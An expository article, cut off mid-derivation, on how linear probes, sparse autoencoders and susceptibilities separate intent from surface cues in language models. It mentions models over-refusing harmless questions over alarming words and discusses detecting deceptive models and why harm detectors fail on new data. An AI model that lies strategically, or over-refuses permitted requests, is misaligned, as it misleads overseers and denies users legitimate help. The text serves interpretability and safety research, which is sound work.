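# Separating intent from surface cues in language models: linear probes, sparse autoencoders and susceptibilities

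## What counts as intent and what counts as a surface cue

Large language models are neural networks that produce text by repeatedly predicting the next piece. The people who build and oversee them often want to know things about a text that its wording does not settle, such as whether a request aims at harm, whether a false answer is a lie or a mistake, or whether a solution is correct. Researchers in interpretability, the field that studies what happens inside such models, look for the answers in a model's internal numbers. But these properties tend to come with surface cues such as wording and length. Harmful requests often contain violent or criminal vocabulary, and good answers are often long, so a method that seems to detect harmful intent or quality may be detecting only these cues.

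Linear probes are simple classifiers trained on a model's internal activations to predict a label. Sparse autoencoders break those activations down into many separate features without using labels. Susceptibilities estimate how a model would respond to a small change in its training data. No published study appears to have run all three on the same test of intent, so any comparison must draw on separate experiments, in which "intent" means quite different things.

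### Tokens, layers and activations

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers. It then processes these lists in a series of steps called layers. Llama 3.1 8B, a fairly small open model, has 32 layers. A token's list at a given layer, typically thousands of numbers long, is called its activation. Layers also mix in information from earlier tokens, so the activation at the last token of a request can reflect the whole request. *Structured but Silent* (Choo, Song and colleagues, 2026) therefore measured activations at the last token of the prompt, before the model began its answer.

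An activation of *d* numbers is a point in a space of *d* dimensions. If the points for harmful requests lie mostly to one side of the points for harmless ones, some direction in the space separates them. For a direction vector *w* and an activation *h*, multiplying the two entry by entry and adding the results gives a number, *w·h*, which measures how far the activation lies along that direction. Much of the work on intent consists of finding such a direction and then debating what it represents.

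### Three senses of intent

Sometimes intent means the user's aim. For *XSTest*, Röttger, Kirk and colleagues (2023) wrote 250 harmless questions that use words similar to those in dangerous ones, then edited them as lightly as they could into 200 questions that a model should refuse. For example, they changed a question about killing a Python process (stopping a running program) into one about killing a person, keeping the verb but changing the user's aim.

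Other work concerns the model's own aim, since a model that states a falsehood may be mistaken rather than lying. Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The MASK Benchmark*, define a lie as a statement that differs from the model's belief and that the model makes so that the receiver will believe it. They define inaccuracy as a false belief. To estimate what the model believes, they ask it the same question several times without pressure and check that the answers agree. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) illustrates the difference with a referee who sincerely but wrongly believes there was a bribe, and who is therefore honest even though his call is untrue.

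Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) set a stricter standard in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*. They want to detect strategic deception, a systematic attempt to cause a false belief in someone else in order to bring about some outcome. A dog that whines at the door when it only wants to play misleads its owner, but it may merely have learned that whining opens doors. A poker player who bluffs acts on a view of what the opponent will think. To tell the two apart, Smith and colleagues propose changing what the audience believes and checking whether the behaviour changes too. By that standard, a model trained to answer wrongly whenever the user is called Alice is probably closer to the dog, because the name triggers its false answers.

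In the remaining sense, intent is the property that designers trained a model to track. The standard case is a reward model, a network that scores answers so that developers can train another model to produce high-scoring ones. Its designers want the score to follow quality. *RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) gives an example about Schrödinger's cat. One reward model gave 4.48 to a correct sentence saying that the thought experiment illustrates superposition, 4.47 to the same sentence with "superposition" wrongly replaced by "entanglement", and 4.66 to a longer version of the wrong sentence.

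A surface cue is a word, phrase, format or length that correlates with an intent, in any of these senses, but is not part of it. The correlation is usually real. According to figures cited in *Patterning in Practice* (Wang, Donoway and Murfet, 2026), the longer answer is preferred 56 to 63% of the time in open collections of human preferences, so a reward model that learns to favour length has learned a real pattern in its training data. A good reward model does not have to ignore length altogether. *One Bias After Another* (2026) sets the standard that length should make no difference to the reward once correctness is held fixed. Its test uses a short correct answer to a school mathematics problem (171 words on average), a wrong answer of similar length (184 words) and a padded correct answer (477 words). If the reward model prefers the short correct answer to the wrong one at a different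 rate than it prefers the padded correct answer to the wrong one, length is affecting the score.

### Quotation, fiction, irony, dual use and code

A text that quotes someone else can contain more than one person's aim. For example, a user who pastes in a threatening letter and asks for a translation is not making the threat. A detector that fires on the letter may correctly identify the writer's intent but be wrong about the user's. XSTest's questions about definitions, such as what armed robbery is, are a simpler, related case because the user mentions a crime without proposing one.

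Fiction in a user's request is fairly easy to classify. Asking how to build a weapon in Minecraft is harmless because the weapon exists only in the game. Whether fiction in a model's answer counts as deception is one of the main disputes about deception data. Ren and colleagues left obvious role-play out of their benchmark and tried to write realistic situations, but they built the intent to mislead into those situations and did not check each answer for it. Smith and colleagues doubt that the intent is always there. When they gave Gemini 2.5 Pro a prompt from the benchmark in which the model plays a secret service agent hiding a security breach from the President, it replied with stage directions about its posture and unflinching gaze, which looks more like writing a scene than deceiving anybody. They also asked four Google models whether such prompts were likely in real use, and three rated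 most groups of the benchmark's prompts much less plausible than prompts from real applications. They concede that asking the question nudges a model towards suspicion.

A prompt can also change the model's belief, which researchers use to judge whether a statement is a lie. When a system prompt told Gemini that it was Qwen, another company's model, Gemini kept to that identity under ordinary questioning, but it did not when the prompt only told it to pretend to be Qwen. Smith and colleagues take this to mean that the first prompt changed what Gemini believed. If so, its false statement was an honest error.

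When a speaker is being ironic, they do not want what their words propose. The figurative questions in XSTest, such as how to make one's wife explode with laughter, can be understood from the sentence alone. But a reader often needs the rest of the conversation to see that a request for a way to poison the office coffee is sarcastic. A test made of single sentences will therefore contain few fair examples of irony.

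Intent is harder to define for dual-use questions. A worried parent and a poisoner can both ask, in identical words, which household chemicals are dangerous to mix. The model computes the same activations for both, so no method of reading those activations can tell the two people apart. At best, a detector can estimate how likely a harmful aim is given the text, or how much harm an answer could do, which is a property of the request and not of the person. Some datasets define intent by rule. Choo and colleagues, who study whether a request calls for looking something up or changing something in the world, label requests by the literal verb, so "find a hotel" counts as looking up even if the user means to book. A probe that predicts those labels perfectly has learned to identify the literal request, not the user's further aim.

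Coded wording is the reverse of the Python example. The aim is harmful, but the user avoids alarming words by using slang or spreading the request over several innocent-looking steps. XSTest cannot test for this because its harmful questions keep most of the vocabulary of the harmless ones, so a detector could do well on XSTest and still miss every harmful request in mild language.

### When the cue usually agrees with the intent

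Take 1,000 requests, half of them harmful, and let the surface cue be an alarming word.

| | Alarming word | No alarming word |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful aim | 450 | 50 |
| Harmless aim | 50 | 450 |

The word agrees with the intent in 900 requests. The other 100 are conflict cases, in which the word points to one answer and the intent to the other. A detector that looks only for the word scores 90% overall but 0% on the conflict cases. On a test set with equal numbers from the four cells, it scores 50%, the same as random guessing.

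In practice, a detector is more likely to rely partly on the cue, which is harder to spot. Suppose another detector is right on 98% of the agreeing cases and 40% of the conflict cases. It scores 92.2% on the full set, barely above the pure word-spotter, but 69% on the balanced set.

Neuroscientists face the same problem when they ask what a brain response represents. In *Clarifying the conceptual dimensions of representation in neuroscience*, Pohl, Walker and colleagues (2024) imagine searching for the response to an apple's ripeness using a variety that is red when ripe and green when not. The search may find a response to colour instead, so they suggest adding a variety that can be both green and ripe, which lets the two features vary independently. They measure sensitivity as *I(s;r)/H(s)*, the share of the uncertainty about a feature *s* that a response *r* removes. In the table above,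 the uncertainty about the aim is 1 bit, and knowing the word-spotter's verdict reduces it to 0.47 bits, so the verdict's sensitivity to harmful aims is 0.53. Among requests that all contain the word, or all lack it, the verdict removes no uncertainty about the aim.

RM-Bench applies this design to reward models. Liu and colleagues prepared every correct and every incorrect answer in three styles (short, detailed, and detailed with formatting) and compared each correct version with each incorrect one. The correct answer has the richer style in Easy comparisons, and the styles match in Normal ones. The incorrect answer has the richer style in Hard comparisons, which makes them conflict cases. As Wang and colleagues note, a reward model that judges content should do well on all three, while one that relies on style should do well on Easy and badly on Hard.

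### AUROC and unfamiliar data

Most detectors give a score rather than a yes-or-no answer. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a detector scores a random positive example above a random negative one, with ties counting half. A value of 1 means that every positive scores above every negative, 0.5 is chance level, and a value below 0.5 means that negatives tend to score above positives. The word-spotter's AUROC is 0.90 on the 1,000 requests, 0 on the conflict cases and 0.5 on the balanced set, so a detector can have a high AUROC on a confounded test without detecting intent.

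It also leaves out the choice of threshold, which anyone who deploys a detector has to make. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) set the thresholds of four probes to catch 90% of the unsafe prompts in XSTest. At the same thresholds, the probes caught between 19 and 34% of the toxic prompts in OR-Bench, which other authors had written using a different method. Their AUROC on OR-Bench was between 0.67 and 0.84, which gives little indication that they would miss so many toxic prompts.

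OR-Bench served there as an out-of-distribution test, one whose examples come from a different source than the training data. An in-distribution test holds back part of the same collection, so any accidental link between wording and label will be in both parts. New data breaks some of those links, but nobody has chosen which ones. A drop in performance can mean that the detector relied on a cue, but all the scores may also have shifted together, or the new dataset's creators may have defined "harmful" differently. Conflict cases give less information than new data about the variety of real use, but more about the cause of an error.

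Probing a later layer may do little to avoid surface cues. *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics* (2026) describes early layers as encoding surface form, middle layers as composing meaning, and late layers as identifying a text's purpose. But in *False Sense of Security* (2025), probes for malicious requests on one Gemma model scored 94.2% on familiar data and 24.0% on unfamiliar data at the first layer, and 99.6% and 34.2% at the last. First-layer activations are still close to the words themselves, so the 94.2% score suggests that wording alone was nearly enough to classify the familiar data.

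### Decodable, isolated, used

Researchers often conflate three claims about intent. An intent is decodable if a classifier can predict it from the activations. A method isolates the intent if its output follows the intent when the cue is held fixed or reversed. The model uses the intent if its behaviour depends on that information.

A probe's accuracy or AUROC on held-out examples is evidence that information can be decoded from activations, but little else. As *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) explains, activations can hold leftovers from earlier processing that no later step uses. Some researchers have nonetheless taken good probe performance to show how a model does its task, according to the review *Probing Classifiers* (2021). Negative results are weaker still, since a probe's failure is poor evidence that the information is absent, according to *Representation in large language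 models* (2025). Even decodability is hard to establish for the model's own aim. Probing suits belief-like states, but *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) finds no obvious way to extend it to goals without independent knowledge of what the goals are. Smith and colleagues raise a practical version of this problem, which is that nobody has enough examples of strategic deception with trustworthy labels.

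Isolating intent requires conflict cases, balanced sets and comparison with a text-only classifier. The comparison matters even for careful minimal pairs, because changing "process" to "person" changes the wording as well as the intent. In the experiments with XSTest and OR-Bench, a text-only classifier reached an AUROC of 0.73 on XSTest, against 0.88 to 0.93 for the probes, so only the difference could reflect more than vocabulary. *Conditional probing* (Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues, 2021) quantifies this comparison by measuring how much information an activation adds to a baseline such as the identity of the word. These checks cover only the cues that researchers thought to include, so a probe that passes a test balanced for alarming words may still rely on sentence length.

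To show that a model uses information in its activations, researchers must alter or remove part of an activation and see whether the model's output changes. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) did this with a probe for truthfulness in *Decodability is Not Causality*. Removing features that mattered both to the probe and to the model's answer flipped up to 27% of the answers, compared with 6% for features that ranked high only for the probe and 1% for random features.

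A model may respond to the surface cue rather than the intent. Röttger and colleagues attribute refusals of harmless questions to an oversensitivity to certain words. If a method finds that the word "kill" caused such a refusal, it has described the model correctly, though it would be a poor detector of harmful users. The three claims need a slightly different version for susceptibilities, which start from training examples instead of activations. Testing isolation then means checking whether the examples that push a model in the same direction share an aim or only a style, and testing influence means retraining the model with different weights on those examples.

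## What linear probes and sparse autoencoders compute

A linear probe and a sparse autoencoder (SAE) both start from a model's activations, but only the probe uses labels. To build a probe for harmful requests, a researcher collects harmful and harmless examples, records an activation for each, and fits a classifier. To build an SAE, the researcher trains it on activations from ordinary text, then works out which of its features relate to harm. Neither method optimizes directly for detecting the user's intent, so whether the result tracks intent or a surface cue depends on the data and on technical choices that seem minor.

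### How a probe turns an activation into a score

A linear probe gives an activation *h* the score *s = w·h + c*, where *w* holds one weight for each entry of the activation and *c* is a constant. The probe predicts the positive label if the score is above zero and the negative label if it is below. Logistic regression, a standard way to fit the weights, converts the score into a probability *p = 1/(1 + exp(−s))* that the label is positive, and adjusts *w* and *c* to minimise the sum of −log *p* over the positive examples and −log(1 − *p*) over the negative ones. A simpler method sets *w* to the average activation of the positive examples minus that of the negative ones, and chooses *c* so that the score is zero halfway between the two averages.

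An activation often has more entries than there are training examples. A linear classifier can then usually separate those examples perfectly, even if their labels are random. Researchers therefore test a probe on held-out examples. They usually also keep the weights small by adding a penalty *λ‖w‖²*, a constant times the sum of the squared weights, to the training loss.

They also have to choose which activation to use. A 50-token prompt in a 32-layer model yields 1,600 activations. They often fit a probe at every layer and keep the one that does best on held-out examples, but this favours whatever predicts the label in that collection, which can include surface cues. Position matters too, because the activation at the last token of the prompt, which Choo and colleagues used, holds only the information that the model has carried forward to it.

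The alternative is to pool, or combine, the scores or activations of many tokens. Suppose one alarming word in a 50-token request scores 5 and every other token scores 0. Averaging gives the request a score of 0.1, while taking the maximum gives it 5, so a probe with maximum pooling can react to a single word. The maximum also tends to rise with text length, because a longer text has more chances of containing a high-scoring token. A detector can therefore be sensitive to length even if the probe's direction has nothing to do with length.

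### Why a probe may use the cue

A probe can use any direction that separates the labels in its training data, so a successful probe shows only that a property is decodable. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of how networks store features, therefore places a successful probe near the lower end of its scale of evidence.

A probe can rely on a surface cue even when the activation encodes the user's aim perfectly, as in the following example. Suppose an activation has two entries. The first, *a*, is +1 if the user's aim is harmful and −1 if it is harmless. The second, *b*, is +3 if the request contains an alarming word and −3 if it does not. Half the requests are harmful, the two entries have the same sign in 90% of requests, and the label equals *a*.

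Least squares minimises the average squared gap between score and label. It gives a weight of 1 to the aim and 0 to the cue, which reproduces every label. Ridge regression minimises the same average plus the penalty *λ‖w‖²*. The average of *a²* is 1, the average of *b²* is 9, and the average of *ab* is 3 × (0.9 − 0.1) = 2.4, so the ridge weights solve two equations:

(1 + λ)·*w*ₐ + 2.4·*w*ᵦ = 1

2.4·*w*ₐ + (9 + λ)·*w*ᵦ = 2.4

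Here *w*ₐ is the weight on the aim and *w*ᵦ is the weight on the cue. With λ = 1, the solution is about *w*ₐ = 0.30 and *w*ᵦ = 0.17. Because the cue's values are three times as large as the aim's, the cue contributes 0.51 to the score and the aim only 0.30. In a conflict case the two contributions have opposite signs and the cue's is larger, so the probe gets every conflict case wrong. Its overall accuracy is still 90%, the same as the word-spotter's in the earlier table of 1,000 requests.

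| Method | Weights (aim, cue) | Contribution of aim | Contribution of cue | Conflict cases correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least squares | (1, 0) | 1 | 0 | all |
| Ridge, λ = 0.1 | (0.79, 0.06) | 0.79 | 0.17 | all |
| Ridge, λ = 1 | (0.30, 0.17) | 0.30 | 0.51 | none |
| Difference of means | (2, 4.8) | 2 | 14.4 | none |

The penalty has this effect because it applies to the weights. To add 1 to the score, the aim needs a weight of 1, which adds a penalty of 1, while the cue needs a weight of only 1/3, which adds a penalty of 1/9. Once λ exceeds about 0.52, the cue contributes more to the score than the aim does. If the researcher first rescales the cue to ±1, ridge regression with λ = 1 gives contributions of 0.40 for the aim and 0.24 for the cue, and the probe again classifies the conflict cases correctly.

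The difference of means does worse because it weights each entry by how far its average shifts between the two classes, and the cue's average shifts a long way only because the cue correlates with the aim. Multiplying the difference by the inverse of the covariance matrix corrects for this correlation and, in this example, gives the least-squares direction. Logistic regression also favours the cue if training starts from zero weights and stops early, because its first step goes in the direction of the difference of means.

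Leaving out the penalty is safe here only because the activation records the aim without error. If *a* had random noise of variance 1, least squares would give weights of about 0.26 on *a* and 0.20 on the cue. The cue would then contribute 0.59, and the probe would misclassify about nine in ten conflict cases. No other linear score has a smaller average squared error on such data. The probe relies mostly on the cue word because *a* is noisy, while the word is recorded without noise and matches the aim 90% of the time. More training data with the same correlation would not change that, but a larger share of conflict cases would. If the cue matched the aim only half the time, its weight would fall to zero.

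### What a sparse autoencoder adds

Real activations carry far more than two properties, and a layer may represent more features than it has entries, which researchers call superposition. The feature directions must then overlap, and Shi and colleagues explain that a readout along one direction also picks up any other active features that overlap with it. If few features are active at once, a nonlinear step can suppress much of this interference. In the smallest case, where two rarely active features share a single dimension, every linear readout leaves at least half the variance of each feature unexplained, but a simple nonlinear readout recovers nearly all of the variance as the features become rarer.

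An SAE is meant to separate the features without anyone specifying them in advance. Its encoder computes *z = f(Eh + p)* and its decoder computes the reconstruction *ĥ = Dz + q*, where *E* and *D* are matrices and *p* and *q* are constant vectors. The vector *z* has one entry per feature, usually many more entries than *h* has, and most of them should be zero on any given token. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (Liu and Deng, 2026) describes each feature as a pair of directions, one from the encoder that determines when the feature is active and one from the decoder that determines what the feature contributes to *ĥ*.

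Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, trained an early version on small Pythia models. Their function *f* was ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, and their loss was *‖h − ĥ‖² + α‖z‖₁*. The first term measures the reconstruction error, and the second is the L1 penalty, the sum of the feature activations times a constant, which pushes most activations to zero. Training could lower the penalty by shrinking the activations and lengthening the decoder directions to compensate, without making more activations zero, so Cunningham and colleagues fixed the length of every direction at 1. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, instead multiplied each activation in the penalty by the length of its decoder direction.

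Templeton and colleagues trained autoencoders with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features on the middle layer of Anthropic's commercial model Claude 3 Sonnet. On average, fewer than 300 features were active on a token, and the reconstructions explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations. Roughly 65% of the features in the largest dictionary were dead, meaning they were never active in a sample of 10 million tokens.

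The L1 penalty also shrinks the features that remain active, since lowering any activation lowers the penalty. Later designs avoid this shrinkage. TopK leaves the *k* largest entries of *z* unchanged and sets the rest to zero, so it needs no penalty. BatchTopK does the same across a batch of tokens, so some tokens can use more features than others. JumpReLU learns a threshold for each feature, leaves values above it unchanged and sets the others to zero, usually with a penalty on the number of active features. If three features have values of 2.0, 0.9 and 0.3 before the activation function is applied, ReLU keeps all three, while TopK with *k* = 2 and JumpReLU with a threshold of 0.5 keep only the first two.

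Each SAE feature is a probe with a direction, a constant and a cut-off. A labelled dataset determines a linear probe's direction, while the reconstruction loss and the sparsity requirement determine an SAE feature's. SAE training uses no labels, so labels cannot introduce a surface cue, but nothing in the training steers a feature towards an intent either.

### Putting labels on features

A newly learned feature has no label, so someone has to work out what it responds to. Cunningham and colleagues automated this step using an existing method. A language model reads passages on which the feature is active, writes a description, and then uses the description to predict the feature's activations on other passages. The feature's score is the correlation between predicted and actual activations. A feature described as responding to the letter W and words beginning with it scored 0.55, while one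 described as "actions performed by a subject or object" scored −0.11. Templeton and colleagues instead asked Claude 3 Opus to rate, from 0 to 3, how well a feature's description fitted the text on which it was active. Such ratings test whether the concept is present when the feature is active, but a detector must also be active whenever the concept is present, which they don't test.

A feature can also get a high label score by responding to a single word. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on trained Pythia models and on versions whose weights they had replaced with random numbers. A language model then used each feature's description to judge whether the feature was active on highlighted tokens. The AUROC of these judgments was similar for trained and random models in many settings,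 although a random model has learned nothing about language. Features from the random models tended to respond to one or a few tokens, while those from the trained models responded to a wider range of tokens in later layers.

Liu and Deng point out that a label based on activating text reflects a correlation, and it doesn't show what the model does with the feature. Identifying intent also requires distinguishing the topic of a text from the model's aim. Templeton and colleagues found features for deception and power-seeking, and they warn that knowing about lies, being able to lie and actually lying are different things. A feature that is active in a novel about a con artist may deserve the label "deception" without indicating whether the model means to deceive its user.

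### Choosing features by contrast

With thousands or millions of features to search, researchers often pick candidates for a concept by comparing two sets of texts. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) describe and test this procedure for reasoning, using one set of texts with step-by-step reasoning and one without. For each text, they take a feature's highest activation on any token. They then compute Cohen's *d*, the difference between the feature's average in the two sets divided by its pooled standard deviation, and keep the 100 features with the largest values. Ranking by AUROC instead led to similar results. Reasoning is a property of the text and the computation behind it rather than an intent, but the method is the same for harmful or deceptive text.

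This procedure has the same weakness as the probe. Reasoning text differs from other text in its logic, but also in how often it contains words such as "so" and "wait", and a feature that responds to either difference can rank highly. In the earlier example of 1,000 requests, 90% of the harmful ones and 10% of the harmless ones contain an alarming word. A feature that is 1 when the word is present and 0 otherwise averages 0.9 on harmful requests and 0.1 on harmless ones, with a standard deviation of 0.3 in each group, so its Cohen's *d* is about 2.7. A feature that tracks the user's aim imperfectly, and is active on 85% of harmful and 15% of harmless requests whatever their wording, has a *d* of about 2.0. The word feature ranks higher, although it is wrong on every conflict case and the aim feature is right on 85% of them.

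Ma and colleagues treat a contrast as a source of hypotheses about features, so they inserted words into other texts to test whether the selected features would respond. They also argue that training an SAE favours cues, even apart from how researchers select features.

### The dimensionality argument

An SAE's L1 penalty is larger for a pattern spread over many orthogonal dictionary directions than for an equally strong pattern along one. If a cue of length 1 always lies along a single direction, one feature with an activation of 1 represents it, and the L1 penalty is 1. A pattern of the same length spread evenly over *k* orthogonal directions needs *k* activations of 1/√*k*, since their squares must add up to 1, so its penalty is *k* × 1/√*k* = √*k*. With *k* = 100, the penalty is 10 for reconstructing the same amount of the activation. If reasoning consists of activity spread over many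 directions and its typical vocabulary occupies only a few, an SAE lowers its loss by keeping the vocabulary and dropping much of the reasoning.

A second version of the argument estimates how much the encoder drops. Ma and colleagues write the activation as *h = a·v₁ + b·g*, where *v₁* is the direction of the cue and *g* is a random vector with average squared length 1 that varies equally in the other *k* − 1 directions. They assume that the encoder finds the best possible *z* for an L1 penalty of strength λ. The reconstructed cue then has size *a* − λ/2, or zero if *a* is less than λ/2. The distributed part, *b·g*, keeps at most a fraction √(2/π)·exp(−*u*²/2)/*u* of its squared length, where *u* = λ√(*k* − 1)/(2*b*). If *a* and *b* are both 1, λ is 0.5 and *k* is 101, then *u* is 2.5. The cue keeps 75% of its size, or 56% of its squared length, and the distributed part keeps at most 1.4%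 of its squared length.

The argument is weaker for TopK, which has no L1 penalty. Ma and colleagues show that *K* active features recover at most a fraction *K*/(*k* − 1) × (2 log(2(*k* − 1)) + 2) of the distributed part. For a fixed *K*, this bound falls towards zero as *k* grows, but it rules nothing out until it drops below 1. With *K* = 64, a common setting, that happens only when the pattern varies in more than about 1,100 directions, and activations in the smallest GPT-2 model have only 768 entries. A pattern spread over 100 directions could keep about 97% of its squared length if all 64 active features were free to represent it.

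The argument also depends on what "distributed" means. If a harmful aim always produced the same pattern over 100 entries of the activation, the SAE could learn a single feature that points along that pattern, and the penalty would be 1, the same as for the cue. The √*k* penalty arises only if the pattern changes from text to text in so many independent ways that no small set of features covers it. The theorem assumes without proof that reasoning varies in this way. Applying it to the user's aim or the model's own aim would require the further assumption that they do too.

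Ma and colleagues acknowledge their theorem's other idealisations. It treats the cue and the reasoning as independent, although they are correlated in real text, and it assumes that the distributed part varies equally in every direction and that the dictionary's directions are orthogonal. They present the result as one bias of sparse methods and do not claim that SAEs are unable to represent reasoning. The information may be spread over many features, or single features may respond to both the cue and the reasoning. Even if a feature is missing, the activation may still contain the information, and a probe on the full activation might find it because the probe has no L1 penalty on feature activations.

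### Why two dictionaries differ

The same activations can have many sparse descriptions. *From Approximation to Emergence*, a 2026 theory of deep learning, warns against treating an SAE's features as the one true set. In classical sparse coding theory, a unique solution requires conditions such as little overlap between any two dictionary directions. According to *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), researchers know little about whether trained SAEs meet these conditions.

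The features an SAE finds depend partly on the size of its dictionary. A small dictionary may have a single feature for dangerous requests where a larger one has separate features for weapons, poisons and burglary, an effect known as feature splitting. In a related effect, absorption, a broad feature stays off on some inputs it should cover because a narrower feature activates instead. Ma and colleagues give the example of a feature for words that start with "s", which is off for the word "short" because that word has its own feature. If the two features were at right angles and each had an activation of 1 on "short", their L1 penalty would be 2. A single feature pointing along their sum needs an activation of √2, for a penalty of only 1.41, so the SAE reduces the penalty by using the narrow feature alone. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026) derives a general condition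 for the best dictionary, which is that while any one feature is off, the others must still reach the extremes of their range. A narrow feature that occurs only together with a broad one breaks this condition. In a search for harmful aims, a feature that seems to represent "dangerous request" could therefore fail to activate on requests about poison.

Two dictionaries can also differ when only the random initialisation changes. A penalised logistic probe has a single best solution, so refitting it to the same data gives the same weights, but an SAE's loss has many local minima. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 TopK autoencoders on the same GPT-2 activations in the same order, changing only the random starting weights. They counted two features as a match if the cosine similarity of their decoder directions was at least 0.7.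 They called a feature stable if it had a match in at least 95% of the other runs and unstable if it had one in at most 5%.

| SAE type on GPT-2 | Average active features | Variance explained | Stable | Unstable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 penalty | 62 | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88.4% | 62.0% | 3.4% |

The L1 version is the most reproducible of the three but reconstructs the activations less accurately. Training for longer improves reproducibility only up to a point, and about 8% of the TopK features were still unstable after 10 billion tokens.

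Unstable features are more often about surface form than stable ones. The word "substring" occurs in 38.9% of the automatic descriptions of unstable features and 11.3% of those of stable ones. Removing unstable features also harms the reconstruction and the model's predictions much less than removing stable ones. Gerasimov and colleagues found that unstable features from different runs cover much the same region of the activation space, which suggests that each run divides that region differently. Retraining with another seed would therefore expose some features that depend on the seed, but it would not separate cues from intents. Many stable features respond to single words, and an alarming word that is common in the training text can produce a similar feature in every run.

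Important features are usually stable, but one group is an exception. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, ranked the features of TopK autoencoders by how much removing them worsened the model's predictions. In GPT-2, 47 of the top 50 had no match in another run, compared with about 27 of 50 random features. The cause is a difference in scale, like the one that made the ridge probe pick up the cue. A few activation entries in the middle layers of many models are enormous, and in some models a single direction *v* therefore accounts for more than 90% of the variance.

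An SAE can rebuild *v* with one feature that points along it, or with two features that tilt away from it by the same angle θ on opposite sides. Each of the two has an activation of 1/(2 cos θ), and their sideways parts cancel. TopK does not favor any of these solutions as long as *k* is at least 2, so each run ends up with a different one. Removing one tilted feature leaves the other's sideways part uncancelled, which makes the removed feature look important. An L1 penalty favors the single feature, because the penalty is 1 for that feature and 1/cos θ for the pair. When Delisle and Tan added such a penalty to TopK on GPT-2, the share of top-50 features with a match in another run rose from 6.4% to 94.9%. This result does not contradict that of Gerasimov and colleagues, because tilted features make up only about 1% of the active dictionary, and the correlation between importance and reproducibility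 across all features is weakly positive. But it does affect the top of the importance ranking, where researchers tend to look.

An SAE can reconstruct activations well and still have these problems. One that Delisle and Tan trained on Qwen-2.5-7B explained 99.96% of the variance overall but only 67% of the variance outside the dominant direction. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, compared autoencoders trained on small amounts of data with a reference trained on 500 million tokens. For one Gemma model, reconstruction was already close to the reference after 5 million tokens, but only 2% of the features had a strict match in the reference dictionary. After 50 million tokens, 29% did.

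## What susceptibilities compute

Unlike linear probes and SAEs, susceptibilities concern a model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. To estimate, without retraining, how the model would respond to a small change in its training data, researchers make many small random changes to its weights and record which of its losses rise and fall together. The loss on a token is −log of the probability that the model gives it, so a better prediction has a lower loss.

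### Measuring a response from random fluctuations

Susceptibilities come from physics, where magnetic susceptibility is the change in a material's magnetisation per unit of applied field. *Susceptibilities and Patterning* (Elliott and Murfet, 2026) introduces them with the Ising model, a grid of spins that each point up or down and tend to align with their neighbours. Heat makes the spins flip at random. A weak field that pushed one spin up would also push up any region that interacts with it. Physicists can work out this response without applying the field, because a region that tends to point up when the spin does would also respond to a push on the spin. The covariance of two quantities, which is the average of their product minus the product of their averages, measures this tendency.

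Elliott and Murfet put a wall down the middle of a 20 × 20 grid, leaving a gap of one site, and drew 20,000 random configurations at each of several temperatures. They then computed the covariance between one spin in the left half and the total of each half. At intermediate temperatures, the covariance with the left half could be 25 times the covariance with the right half or more, which revealed the wall without looking at the grid's layout. Near the critical temperature, where correlations extend across the whole grid, the ratio fell towards 1 and no longer revealed the wall. The choice of temperature also matters for neural networks.

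### The local posterior, the observable and the shifted data

*Structural Inference* (Baker, Wang and colleagues, 2025) applies this method to language models. The weights replace the spins, the loss replaces the energy, and a change in the training data replaces the field.

The local posterior is a probability distribution over weights near the trained model that favours weights with low loss. If *L(w)* is the average loss on the training distribution *q* and *w₀* stands for the trained weights, the local posterior is

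*p(w)* ∝ exp(−*nβ·L(w)* − (γ/2)·‖*w − w₀*‖²)

The number *nβ* acts as an inverse temperature. The larger it is, the more strongly the distribution avoids weights with a high loss. The constant γ keeps the weights close to the trained ones. (Baker and colleagues call the version defined by the loss on the full data distribution the annealed posterior, while some later papers call the same thing the quenched posterior.)

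An observable φ is any number computable from the weights. *Susceptibilities for Neural Networks Learning from Physical Data* (2026) always uses the loss on some dataset. Baker and colleagues mostly use the rise in average loss, *L(w) − L(w₀)*, when only one component's weights change from their trained values. Their components are attention heads, the parts of a layer that bring in information from earlier tokens.

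The shifted data distribution is a mixture *q_h* = (1 − *h*)·*q* + *h·q′*, where *q′* is another collection of text, such as legal documents or harmful requests. With *h* = 0.1, a tenth of the data comes from *q′*. The average loss on the mixture is *L* + *h*·Δ*L*, where Δ*L* is the average loss on *q′* minus the average loss on *q*.

The shift changes the local posterior and therefore ⟨φ⟩, the average of φ under that posterior. The susceptibility χ is the derivative of ⟨φ⟩ with respect to *h* at *h* = 0, divided by *nβ*.

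### Why the response equals minus a covariance

Let *r(w)* be the unnormalised probability of the weights *w* before the shift, the exponential in the formula above. The shift adds *h*·Δ*L* to the loss, which multiplies *r(w)* by exp(−*nβh*·Δ*L(w)*). The average of φ after the shift is therefore a ratio *N(h)/Z(h)*, where

*N(h)* = ∫ φ·*r*·exp(−*nβh*·Δ*L*) d*w* and *Z(h)* = ∫ *r*·exp(−*nβh*·Δ*L*) d*w*.

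At *h* = 0, the derivative of the exponential is −*nβ*·Δ*L*. Differentiating *N* and *Z* and dividing each result by *Z*(0) turns the integrals into averages:

*N′/Z* = −*nβ*·⟨φ·Δ*L*⟩ and *Z′/Z* = −*nβ*·⟨Δ*L*⟩.

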